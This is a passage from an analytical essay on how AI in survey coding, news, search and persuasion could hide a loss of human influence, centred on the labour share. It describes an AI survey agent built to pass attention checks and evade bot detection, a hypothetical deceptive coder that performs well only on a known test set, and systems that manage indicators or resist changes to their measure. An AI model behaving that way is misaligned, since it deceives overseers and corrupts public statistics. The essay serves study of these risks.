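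Yet the estimated net effect across the broadest occupational groups ranged only from −0.2% to +0.3%, and the headline labour figures barely changed. Most of the miscoded people had probably landed in a similar occupation. Miscoding therefore affects totals much less than details, and it does not affect the national wage bill, because moving a worker from one category to another does not change the wages paid. But it can distort an occupational series meant to show AI displacing a particular kind of worker.

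The office could estimate the damage because it had interviewed some people both before and after the change. If someone had been in the same job for a year but their occupational group had changed, and the new list didn't account for it, the fault was the likely reason. The office could also plan to recode the data, since the original answers still existed. This stage was therefore checkable in the strong sense from the previous section, which allows recovery. The announcement still came a year and a half after the first bad data, and any such delay adds to the time people need to notice a loss of influence.

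### Survey Assist and the wording of questions

The Census Bureau's system codes answers that people would have written anyway, whereas a tool that ONS is developing helps decide what people are asked. The tool is meant for the Transformed Labour Force Survey, an online survey that will replace Britain's Labour Force Survey. ONS's *Survey Assist*, a public record of the tool from October 2025, describes how it works.

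A respondent types in their job and industry. If the industry answer matches a single code, as "primary school" does, the tool can suggest that code at once. If it could match several, as "school" could, the tool searches the official descriptions for the closest candidates, and a Google language model judges whether the answer is good enough to choose between them. If it isn't, the model writes follow-up questions (one open and one closed in the prototype) and uses the replies to settle on a code. In October 2025 the tool used Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, and did this only for industry, with occupation to come later. ONS intends to tell respondents that AI wrote the follow-up questions and to let them skip any that seem inappropriate.

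With Survey Assist, a model would ask respondents follow-up questions, so AI would enter the recording of answers as well as their analysis. This makes checking harder, because an auditor can recode an old answer but cannot find out how the same person would have answered a different question. A shop manager who also serves customers may sound like a manager or a sales assistant, depending on what the model asks. However, respondents give their first answer before the model asks anything. If ONS keeps the code based only on that answer alongside the final code, statisticians can see how far the follow-up questions change the results. The test version already displays both codes, and ONS will probably mark which final codes came from a follow-up.

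During the trials, clerks check whether Survey Assist has chosen correctly. According to ONS, this "will not be possible" in regular operation because of the volume of data. ONS attributes most of the loss of human involvement to the change of survey. Clerks do some of the coding for the old Labour Force Survey, but a program already does all of it for the new survey by matching answers to an index. Survey Assist would mostly replace that simpler program rather than clerks.

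Instead of clerical review, ONS plans to test the tool on a fixed set of answers that people have coded, both regularly and whenever Google updates the model. This is a sensible way to detect changes in the model, but it is less good at showing whether the tool can handle new kinds of job, because the set contains none that appeared after it was compiled. It also can't show directly how live respondents react to the model's questions. A deceptive system might also recognise the set and code it perfectly while miscoding live answers, a weakness Rivest also saw in testing voting machines. Checking randomly chosen live answers by hand would avoid this problem.

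ONS also expects its analysts to investigate totals that look implausible before publishing them. This should catch a sudden jump in the number of accountants, but it would probably miss a slow drift towards what the analysts already expect, because the totals would look plausible.

Survey Assist seems to be still in development. ONS listed it as "pre-deployment" in October 2025. A later page for its program code, *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) Utilities*, includes steps for coding occupations and directs further development to newer repositories. The survey it is meant for isn't ready either. McKeown and Lambert (2026) report in *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey* that a first assessment in July 2026 confirmed this, and they list industry and occupation data among the problems still to solve. A second full assessment is due in July 2027, and if it goes well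 ONS will switch its headline labour statistics to the new survey that November. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Progress against 2025 recommendations* also lists the accuracy of self-reported industry and occupation among the difficulties ONS has yet to overcome. ONS clearly needs something like Survey Assist, but neither source gives a date for it.

### When an AI system answers the survey

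Statistical offices can choose whether to use AI for coding, but they have less control over whether people or AI systems answer their questions. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, point out that platforms that recruit people for online studies appeal to researchers largely because they promise "100% human" responses. If AI systems answer instead, the recording stage has already failed, and even perfect coding afterwards can't correct it.

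In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tests an AI agent built to answer online surveys as a person would. The agent has two layers. One reads the survey page and enters the answers, with human-looking mouse movements, pauses for reading and occasional typing mistakes. The other is a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini in most of the tests. It receives a made-up person's age, sex, race, education, income, state and party, and remembers its earlier answers to stay consistent. A single prompt of about 500 words tells it how to behave but gives no guidance on particular questions.

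Researchers often include attention checks, questions meant to expose people who aren't reading or simple programs that answer at random. Westwood collected 20 of these from published papers and gave each one to the AI agent 300 times, with a new invented persona each time. The agent made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. Researchers have also tried to catch AI systems with tasks that few people can do, such as writing code in FORTRAN or reciting the Constitution, but the agent declined 97.7% of these. It also matched its knowledge to the persona's education, naming 95.5% of state capitals correctly when playing people with postgraduate degrees and 30% when playing people who had not finished high school.

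The agent also slanted its answers when instructed to. It named China as America's main military rival 86.3% of the time by default, but only 11.7% of the time after Westwood added one sentence telling it never to answer in a way that was negative towards China. He then calculated that between 10 and 52 such agents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents, and so few agents were needed because the leads were small. A lead of one percentage point in a poll that size is about 16 people.

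The experiment shows that an AI system can complete a survey convincingly once it has got in. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood draws much larger conclusions than this, and that he runs three different things together:

- a person who asks a chatbot for help with an answer;
- an agent that completes a survey after somebody gives it the link;
- an agent that joins a survey company's panel and keeps up a false identity there without human help.

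Westwood demonstrated the second. The third would be far more dangerous, but it is harder to do, because the better companies check devices, keep long records of each member's behaviour and look for unusual patterns across surveys. Rothschild and colleagues also object that Westwood has not released his code, so nobody can repeat the test. They criticise missing benchmarks too, chiefly in a later paper he co-wrote. They think that paper overstates how many people get help from AI, because it doesn't seem to apply the usual countermeasures before counting.

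*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the five critics' reply in May 2026. One of the critics works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it. Their distinction is still useful, and Westwood concedes part of it, noting that an attacker would need false accounts and would have to get them selected for the survey.

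A study from April 2026, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for AI agents among actual online survey respondents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, it flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, but about 16% of 400 from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The study's abstract instead lists thirteen conditions on ten platforms and puts the Mechanical Turk figure at 11–16%. Even the flagged Mechanical Turk responses probably didn't come from modern AI. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, like the output of the crude scripts that have troubled online surveys for decades. Three chatbots that the researchers tested on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

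Prolific paid for this study, built the detector, and employs two of the study's authors, including the lead author, Andrew Gordon. Westwood declined an invitation to take part. He objects that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and that outsiders can't verify the result because the company hasn't let them use the detector.

In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys that five AI systems had completed and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. Its true miss rate for systems like those is therefore probably below about 2.4%. But the trial doesn't give a miss rate for agents designed to get past this detector, which are the agents that matter for premise 3. The study also recruited people with high approval ratings for earlier work, and they may be better behaved than survey respondents generally.

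Another preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found far more. Between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its own tests, compared with 2.4% of people who took the same tests in person. If people failed at that same 2.4% rate online and the tests caught every agent, about 4% of participants on the best platform and nearly 40% on the worst would have been AI. But people may well not fail at the same rate online, because at home they can ask a chatbot for help, while in a supervised room they generally can't. Some of those who failed may therefore belong to the first group that Rothschild and colleagues distinguish.

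That group could be large. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of Prolific participants admitted to using AI on open-ended questions. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* looked for signs of AI use in the keystrokes of 928 participants on the same platform. Checking keystrokes seems a good way to catch people who paste in a chatbot's answer, but it may miss Westwood's agent, which types its answers one letter at a time.

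Fully autonomous agents have begun to appear in surveys. CloudResearch's *The Bots Have Arrived* reports the first ones the company is confident it has detected, at less than 0.1% of its traffic. CloudResearch sells access to survey participants, so it has some reason to report a low number, though it also had a reason not to announce the problem at all.

In the first half of 2026, AI agents were probably still rare on well-run platforms, and much less common than people who got help from chatbots. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

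Official labour surveys are better protected than any of these platforms because they choose their respondents, usually by drawing addresses. Westwood thinks samples of that kind are probably immune. An invited household could still let an AI assistant fill in the form, but nobody can sign up invented households. Indicators that depend on cheap online panels are most at risk, and these could easily include surveys of how much people rely on AI or how close they feel to it.

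### What drives the change, and how far it has gone

Cost is clearly one driver of the change. *Creating an Automated Industry and Occupation Coding Process* gives it as the reason for the Census Bureau's first autocoder, and ONS Data Science Campus' *Automated coding of Standard Industrial and Occupational Classifications (SIC/SOC)* calls reducing expensive manual coding "an office priority". In Zambia, interviewers for the national labour survey assign the codes in the field. Rossow (2025) considers this slow and prone to error, and proposes using a language model instead. *SOCbot* (2026) describes a British system that, like Survey Assist, codes occupations during the interview and asks for more detail when needed. It was about as reliable as trained human coders and could lower costs.

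Competition seems to matter much less. A national statistical office has hardly any rivals, and it doesn't go bankrupt if another country codes its jobs more cheaply. In Britain, the other main pressure has been falling survey participation. The response rate of the Labour Force Survey fell from 39% in 2019 to 13% in 2023, according to City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation*. ONS temporarily stopped producing estimates from the survey in 2023, according to OSR's *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026), and has been developing the online replacement in response. An online form has no interviewer who can ask "what sort of school?", and Survey Assist is an attempt to fill that gap. Here AI comes in after people have already left, rather than by outcompeting them.

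Several things slow the adoption of AI. Statistics Netherlands began researching language models in September 2023, and considered sorting text into statistical categories one of their most promising uses. But Ponsen, Puts and Toepoel (2025), in *How to cope with innovation and the pace of change*, report that "nothing has made it to production yet". They explain that governments rely on official statistics to be accurate, while AI systems can produce flawed results that nobody fully understands. The office also limited its research to open-source models it could run on its own computers. The field moved so fast that the best of these fell 90 places in a public ranking in about six months.

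The gains can also be small. In an early ONS experiment, Data Science Campus found that a language model was only slightly better than logistic regression at matching clerks' most detailed industry codes. The Census Bureau's new system takes about six hours to run, compared with 20 minutes for the old one, and Beckhusen and colleagues think simple rules still handle some answers better.

Statistical offices can also bring people back into data collection. HRreview's *Jobs data reliability questioned after ONS survey mistake* reported that ONS had expanded its field workforce and expected to collect as many responses to the old Labour Force Survey in July 2026 as before the pandemic. In reply to a freedom of information request, ONS (2026) said that its office staff may use approved tools such as Microsoft's Copilot, but have no general instruction to do so and remain accountable for what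 they produce.

The record therefore supports "increasingly" better than "eventually". The share of Census Bureau cases that go to a clerk has fallen from 100% to about 70% and now to 48%. It could keep falling without anyone deciding it should, because a better model will code more cases at the same 6% error rate. Almost complete automation is a reasonable forecast for that one operation. The evidence for statistical offices as a whole is much thinner, with one large system in production, one in development and a number of experiments. None of it concerns the payroll records behind the labour share. An office could also decide to keep some human coders permanently, and coding a random sample would take far fewer of them than coding two million cases a year.

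Premise 2 doesn't require AI to do all the work at a stage, though, and by the end of 2025 American statistics that use the survey's new job codes were no longer free of AI.

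## How AI enters the spread and interpretation of findings

Most people learn of a statistic from a source other than the agency that produced it. An American who knows that workers' pay has fallen below half of national income probably read it in a newspaper, a social media feed or the summary at the top of a search page. Premise 2 could therefore hold for the labour share even if statistical agencies used no AI.

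### AI-written news and web pages

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, gathered 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. They ran each one through Pangram, a commercial program that checks text for statistical patterns typical of AI writing. It labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and another 3.9% a mixture of human and AI writing.

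False alarms explain very little of this. Among 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, Pangram flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate it would have wrongly flagged about 190 of the newspaper articles, and it flagged some 17,000. Its misses are harder to estimate. GPTZero, a rival detector, matched only 78% of a sample of Pangram's AI labels. Pangram also can't distinguish a "mixed" article half drafted by AI from one in which AI only polished the reporter's sentences. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, so an independent count would be useful.

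AI writing was much more common at small papers. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at the rest, which fits the idea that cost drives adoption. At the *Wall Street Journal*, where Lahart's article on the labour share appeared, the rate was 0.74% for news but 4.99% for opinion pieces. The *New York Times* and *Washington Post* showed the same pattern. Guest contributors such as politicians, executives and scientists accounted for most of the AI use in opinion pieces, and regular columnists hardly used it. Readers go to opinion pages to learn what a figure means, so at these papers AI has spread further into interpretation than into reporting.

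Readers would seldom know that a news article was written with AI. Russell and colleagues examined 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed it. The conference version (Russell et al., 2026) reports five disclosures in 100 articles. Sometimes the reporter may not know either. A *Calexico Chronicle* story that the AI detector Pangram judged to be human-written included a quotation that somebody had probably produced with AI before sending it in.

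In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used an openly available version of Pangram to check 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, for signs of AI writing. In July 2026, 10% of a random sample of 10,000 pages showed such signs. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, more than a third did.

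On .gov sites, which carry official US statistics, the rate was only about 1%. The 10% is the right figure to compare it with, because both include pages older than ChatGPT. The 1% is uncertain because it is based on about five pages that looked AI-written, out of 669 sampled in early 2026. Some of the five are probably false alarms, since the same detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021. Still, a reader who opens the government's own table will most likely find something people wrote, even if AI wrote the article about it.

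The marketing agency Graphite got a higher figure for new articles, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*. Graphite ran 55,400 articles and listicles through three detectors and concluded that AI had produced most of the text in about half of recent ones. The share reached 48% within two years of ChatGPT's release and has hardly moved since early 2025. Pew's upward trend is consistent with this, because the web is full of old pages and AI's share of the whole can keep rising for years after its share of new writing levels off.

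### Feeds, search pages and chatbots

AI is most widely used in news distribution to rank stories rather than write them. Social media and video platforms, whose feeds rely on machine-learned ranking, are now a source of news for 54% of people, slightly ahead of television (52%) and news websites (51%). *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026) takes these figures from the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report, which surveyed nearly 100,000 people in 48 countries online in January and February 2026. The share who get news only from these platforms has doubled to 12%.

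The effect of a ranking system on news is hard to measure from outside. Use of Facebook for news began to grow again after the company changed its algorithm in 2025 to make publishers' posts more prominent. That timing is what one would expect if ranking matters, though it doesn't prove it. A change in the other direction could push every article about the labour share out of view without making any of them inaccurate. Checking the articles they do see against the official table would not show readers what was missing.

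Search pages have changed more visibly. By Google's count, its AI Overviews, which answer a query in prose above the usual links, reached more than two billion people in 2025. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries from a computer in Virginia over 40 days in March and April 2026. A summary appeared for 13.7% of all queries, but for 64.7% of those worded as questions. Summaries appeared less often for politically sensitive topics. Someone who asks "are workers getting a smaller share of income?" is therefore much more likely to get an answer written by AI than someone who types "labour share".

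AI search summaries make people less likely to click through to other pages. In a field experiment that Agarwal (2026) presented, a browser extension removed AI Overviews for a random group of users and left them in place for the rest. More than 1,000 people took part for two weeks in early 2026, according to ProMarket, an online economics publication. When a summary appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8%, and searches that ended without any click rose by 34.5%. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which covers a month of browsing by 900 Americans, reports that they clicked on a source cited in a summary in only about 1% of visits.

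These lost clicks may also push newspapers towards AI. At least half of the pages that AI Overviews cited in the study by Xu and colleagues carried advertising, so publishers lose income when readers stay on Google. That loss gives a local paper one more reason to let AI write its weather report. This link is only an inference, but if it is right, competition is a stronger force in news than in official statistics.

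Chatbots are still a minor source of news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the same Digital News Report, finds that 10% of people use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call them their main source. Use did not grow in Britain (4%) or the United States (6%).

Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% say they always or often click through to the original story, according to Tobitt. The report's figure for all respondents across 27 countries is 4%, compared with 19% for search, but most of those respondents don't use chatbots for news. People may well overstate how often they click through, because the habit reflects well on them. The 1% figure from observed behaviour on Google suggests that they do, although it concerns search summaries rather than chatbots.

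### When AI misreports a finding

Once a finding reaches people, AI can affect how they interpret it by misreporting it, by arguing for one reading of it, or by supplying the words and comparisons they use to think about it. Misreporting is the easiest of these to study. For the European Broadcasting Union and BBC study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave, in 14 languages, to questions about the news.

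The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the assistants' answers, according to EBU's press release (2025). Poor sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, while 20% of answers had major problems of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. Broadcasters compete with these assistants for audiences and may judge them strictly, but they also reported progress. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier study to 37% in this one (EBU, 2025). Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the 45% shouldn't be taken as a current error rate.

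Google's summaries did better on a narrower test. Xu and colleagues split them into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages the summary cited. For 4.1% of the claims, the cited pages contradicted the claim or conflicted with one another. Another 7.0% of the claims did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. A language model extracted and judged the claims, so anyone who relies on these percentages also relies on AI.

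Neither study measured what readers went on to believe. Some mistakes would do little damage to an indicator over time, because they add noise without tending to hide a decline. For instance, one assistant might confuse the two official labour-share series and report a collapse over one summer, and another might make the opposite mistake.

People can also catch such errors without AI by opening the table, but errors in an AI summary are harder to correct publicly than errors in a newspaper article. All readers of the article see the same words, so one careful reader can alert the rest. When the same search produced a Google summary on two different days, the wording matched in only 0.06% of cases and the set of cited pages in 0.24%, so someone who finds a mistake in today's summary doesn't know who else saw it. Citations may add to the problem. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large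 experiment in which links raised people's trust in an answer even when the links were wrong or invented.

### When AI argues for a meaning

A citizen may know the right figure but not whether to worry about it, and AI systems are good at persuading people on such questions when instructed to. In the most demanding test so far, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers from a fundraising firm. In the main experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again.

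A conversation with AI moved people about 13 points towards the position it argued for, compared with a chat about something unrelated. The human debaters moved people 8.3 points, although they had chosen the issues, prepared for three weeks and stood to win cash prizes. Coaching against the AI that had beaten them did not help them significantly.

The AI's advantage in persuasion came mostly from volume. It replied within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true. People's sense that the other party had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

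The effect faded, though. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, usually after ten. Among those who answered, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported a slower start to the decline, with 36% to 42% of the effect of a talk with GPT-4o remaining after one month.

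An effect of two points out of a hundred could decide a close referendum. A single conversation seems much less important for an indicator that people have to follow for years, because most of its effect will have gone before the next annual figure comes out. Repeated conversations could matter more, and Bestvater and colleagues note that 24% of American adults use chatbots daily, but neither persuasion study shows whether the effects add up. Participants in these experiments were also paid, and most readers won't spend 14 minutes debating national income with a chatbot.

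AI may not need a conversation to change how people see a finding. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which implies that the message alone moved opinion by about seven points. Search summaries are even shorter, but they also influenced readers in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), where about 2,000 people browsed mock search pages on four debated issues, including raw milk. A summary that stressed benefits or harms shifted their attitudes, their intentions and the policies they supported, even when it appeared halfway down the page. It had more influence on people who knew little about the topic, and nearly everybody knows little about the labour share.

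All these systems had instructions or wording that favoured one side. They show how AI can affect an interpretation, but not how often ordinary assistants do so without being told to.

### When AI's habits pass into speech

People also pick things up from AI that nobody is trying to teach them, and vocabulary is the best-studied case. Researchers prefer to look for AI's influence on vocabulary in speech because, as *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) points out, it is often impossible to establish who wrote a text. An essay may contain words typical of AI because AI wrote it, so unrehearsed conversation is better evidence that people use those words themselves.

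Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues first posted *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* in 2024 and have since extended its data to April 2026. They transcribed 824,634 podcast episodes that a trained classifier had judged to be spontaneous. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they combined words it doesn't favour into a comparison series that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. The gap that opened between the two afterwards is their estimate of ChatGPT's effect.

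In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to 44% above its comparison series 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, then fell to 15% below it by the end of the data. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" also rose, but stayed up. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, 13 of them by a clear margin.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 players had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

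A person who says "meticulous" more often has not necessarily changed their mind about anything, so this is evidence that AI can influence people's wording, not that it changes their opinions. The experiment also followed people for minutes, not months. Yakura and colleagues leave open which more consequential associations might spread in the same way. It is worrying for standards of what is normal that so few people noticed the influence. Someone who has argued with a chatbot knows that it took a side, but someone who has merely absorbed its usual way of describing things has no particular moment to look back on and distrust.

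### An accurate number and a borrowed standard

Interpreting 49.6% requires a comparison. It is more than eight points below the peak of about 58% in 1970, which looks like a historic change, but only 1.3 points below the 50.9% for 2025, which looks like a poor year. Both comparisons are accurate and would pass a check against official tables. A person who learned from an AI assistant which comparison to make could read the figure on a page no AI had altered and still reach a judgement that AI had shaped.

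Interpretation is the hardest stage to keep outside AI mediation. People can keep original pay records in a locked room and post a table on a public website, but their sense of what is normal comes from everything they read and hear.

Standards of normality can also drift in a way that hides a steady trend. Fisheries scientists call this a shifting baseline: each generation takes the fish stocks of its own youth as natural and so underestimates the total loss. Suppose the labour share falls by *d* points a year and people compare each reading with the one from *k* years before. They always see a fall of

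*kd*

points, however long the decline has lasted. Between 2021 and 2025 the share fell by about half a point a year. If that continued and people looked back two years, they would see a one-point fall each time, while over 20 years the share would drop by ten points. Anyone who had decided to worry only about a fall of three points would never worry.

A few AI assistants serve a great many people, so many readers may get the same comparison. If readers each choose their own, some will look back far enough to be alarmed and will tell the others. If they all ask the same assistant whether 49.6% is normal, and it answers with last year's figure because most news stories do, they will all be reassured. Their judgements are then no longer error-independent, in the sense used earlier, even though each person made their own. People also forget the past without AI, and an assistant could remind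 them of the 1970 figure.

Many people who use chatbots for news already use them in roughly this way. The Reuters Institute found that 42% of these users ask follow-up questions about a story, 30% want the news made easier to understand, and 33% ask how reliable a source is. Since 10% of people use chatbots for news, the last group is only about 3% of the public, but its members rely on the chatbot for part of the checking as well as the explanation.

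It will also become harder to find out how far standards have moved. Yakura and colleagues could detect ChatGPT's influence because they had years of recordings from before its release, and because millions of people then spent about 18 months using one dominant model with unusual word choices. People now use many models, whose word choices are less distinctive. And nobody has a comparable archive of what people considered a normal labour share in 2021, unless a survey happened to include the question.

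### Plateaus, distrust and conversation

Chatbot use for news has stalled in Britain and the United States, and AI's share of new articles has stayed near half, which is some evidence against premise 2. These plateaus are a good reason to doubt that AI will soon replace all other sources, and readers can still find a second account written by a person. But half of all new articles is more than enough to support premise 2. The chatbot figures also leave out ranked feeds and search summaries, which reach people who never chose to use AI. The plateau in articles could also be false if the detector missed text that came from newer models or that people had edited.

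The decline of "delve" is more encouraging, because it suggests that people can drop an AI habit once they recognise it. Speakers abandoned the word after newspapers and social media had made it known as a sign of machine writing, but they still use other AI-favoured words that never became notorious. OpenAI's later models had also stopped favouring "delve", so human resistance may not fully explain its decline.

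Public distrust probably slows adoption. Only 20% of people trust news from chatbots, and in Britain only 6% trust AI answers. The Reuters Institute finds that trust and use are much more closely linked for chatbots than for social media. Yet distrust protects people only when they know AI is involved, and newspapers rarely tell them. Even a label may not be enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Trust is also higher among the people most exposed, with 44% of chatbot users trusting the news they get there.

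An accurate report on the labour share won't persuade someone who believes neither chatbots nor newspapers, though that person is also hard to mislead about it. Trust in news of any kind has fallen to 30% in Britain and 25% in the United States, according to Tobitt.

Face-to-face talk is the strongest of these counterweights. AI's advantage over human debaters depended on sending long messages instantly, which nobody does in person. Hackenburg and colleagues also point to earlier field experiments in which canvassers durably changed people's political attitudes through long conversations. People talking face to face can ask each other where a claim came from and pass on what they know first-hand, such as redundancies at a local firm or an official who could no longer explain a decision.

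Talk is therefore a fairly good answer to premise 2 for events that people witness, but a poor one for a national statistic, because people can only repeat what they have read about it. The podcasts that Yakura and colleagues studied were also conversations, and they still picked up AI's vocabulary. Two friends who agree that 49.6% is about normal may both have got the idea from the same assistant.

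## How capable systems could manage an indicator

An assistant that calls 49.6% normal because most news stories do isn't trying to reassure anyone. Premise 4 makes the stronger claim that sufficiently capable systems will produce good readings if they gain from them. The result would be a *managed indicator*, which systems keep favourable while what it was meant to measure changes. Governments and firms managed their figures long before AI, so the idea is not far-fetched.

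### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart first stated Goodhart's law in 1975, in a remark about British monetary policy, and people have since applied it so widely that its meaning has become unclear. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four ways a measure *M* can diverge from the goal *G* it stands for. Here *G* is human influence, and *M* could be the labour share.

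In the *regressional* variant, *M* equals *G* plus some random error, so anyone who picks out the highest values of *M* also picks out large errors. Suppose somebody compares labour shares across many countries, and true influence and error are normally distributed and vary by the same amount. A country whose labour share is ten points above average then owes about five of those points to error, perhaps because its law partners happen to draw salaries instead of profits. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable, because no measure is exact. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with AI agents, describes it as the easiest to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount its highest readings.

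In the *extremal* variant, the world moves outside the range in which people observed the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. Economists have only seen the labour share in economies that needed human labour, where a high share was evidence that workers had some leverage. If AI did most of the work, competition might make that work so cheap that it made up very little of national income. Most income could then go to people in the few jobs where customers insist on a human. The labour share might be higher than in 1970 even while AI systems ran the power stations, the courts and the army. *Embedded Agency* notes that this variant is harder to foresee than the regressional one, because behaviour changes sharply as a system grows.

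The *causal* variant occurs when an intervention breaks the link between an indicator and what it measures. If a teacher changes the marks on a test, the marks no longer measure what the pupils learned. Similarly, a government worried about the labour share could raise it at once by setting wages by law. A high share had been evidence of workers' influence because they needed leverage to get it, but after the law it would mostly reflect the legal wage.

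The *adversarial* variant needs a second agent with aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant connect it with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. They also describe the "cobra effect", named after a story, possibly a legend, in which British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. A government that rewarded firms for leaving decisions to humans might get a similar response. If AI makes 80 of a firm's 100 important decisions, the human share is 20%. The firm could give its staff 900 trivial decisions as well, count all 1,000 equally, and report a human share of 92%.

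Premise 4 describes only the adversarial variant, because it is the only one in which an agent has its own reason to want a good reading. The extremal variant may be a greater danger to the labour share as an indicator. It could produce a reassuring figure without anyone managing it, so there would be no manipulator to detect.

### When a measure leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out what happens when a machine pursues a measure that omits part of what people care about. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but resources are limited. People give the machine a measure that counts only some of these attributes, and the machine raises it as far as it can.

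The paper's example is a content feed that pursues advertising revenue and engagement at the expense of variety and the community's well-being. The same arithmetic can describe disempowerment. Suppose people value four things equally: pay, consumption, a say at work and a say in politics. Limited resources mean that the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. At the start, pay and consumption are at 1 each and both kinds of say are at 7, for a total of 16. A machine instructed to raise pay and consumption increases the total at first, to 20 when all four amounts are at 5. But it carries on, because its measure includes only pay and consumption, and it stops when those are at about 7.07 each and people have no say at work or in politics. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start, although the machine's measure has risen the whole way, from 2 to 14.1.

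Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the measure omits ends up at its minimum. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the machine can trade a little of it for a little more of something the measure includes. They also proved that people can end up below any given level of welfare if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough and the world becomes either impossible or undesirable when pushed too far in any direction. Diminishing returns satisfy the second condition, with some technical restrictions. Choosing better attributes to measure doesn't avoid the result unless the measure includes every one.

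Every disempowerment indicator leaves a lot out. But the theorem describes a machine that pursues a fixed measure without limit, and nobody is pursuing the labour share that way. The theorem also gives no timescale, so pay and influence might rise together for decades before one started to grow at the other's expense, just as people became better off in the first part of the example.

The same model includes two remedies. The machine could leave every omitted attribute as it was, or people could regularly revise the measure to include whatever they currently care about most. Revision works if the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for people to react. But this result depends on people being able to see the true state of the world at each revision, including the attributes they left out, and a society that depends on indicators doesn't have that view. Zhuang and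 Hadfield-Menell add that the machine must not hinder people from changing the measure, but a system with a stake in the current measure might well do so.

Later papers distinguish errors by how much harm they do. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) again treats the measure as the goal plus an error. If the error follows a normal distribution, choosing higher values of the measure still tends to help, but with diminishing returns. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the highest values of the measure go with worse outcomes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. Dropping it matters for disempowerment because a system that hides a loss of influence creates larger errors when influence is lower.

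### Altering, propping up and changing the subject

A system can make an indicator look good by *altering the reading*, for example by entering false wages, miscoding workers or misreporting the published figure. It needs access to at least one of the four stages to do this, and a hand check has a good chance of catching the alteration if the original records survive.

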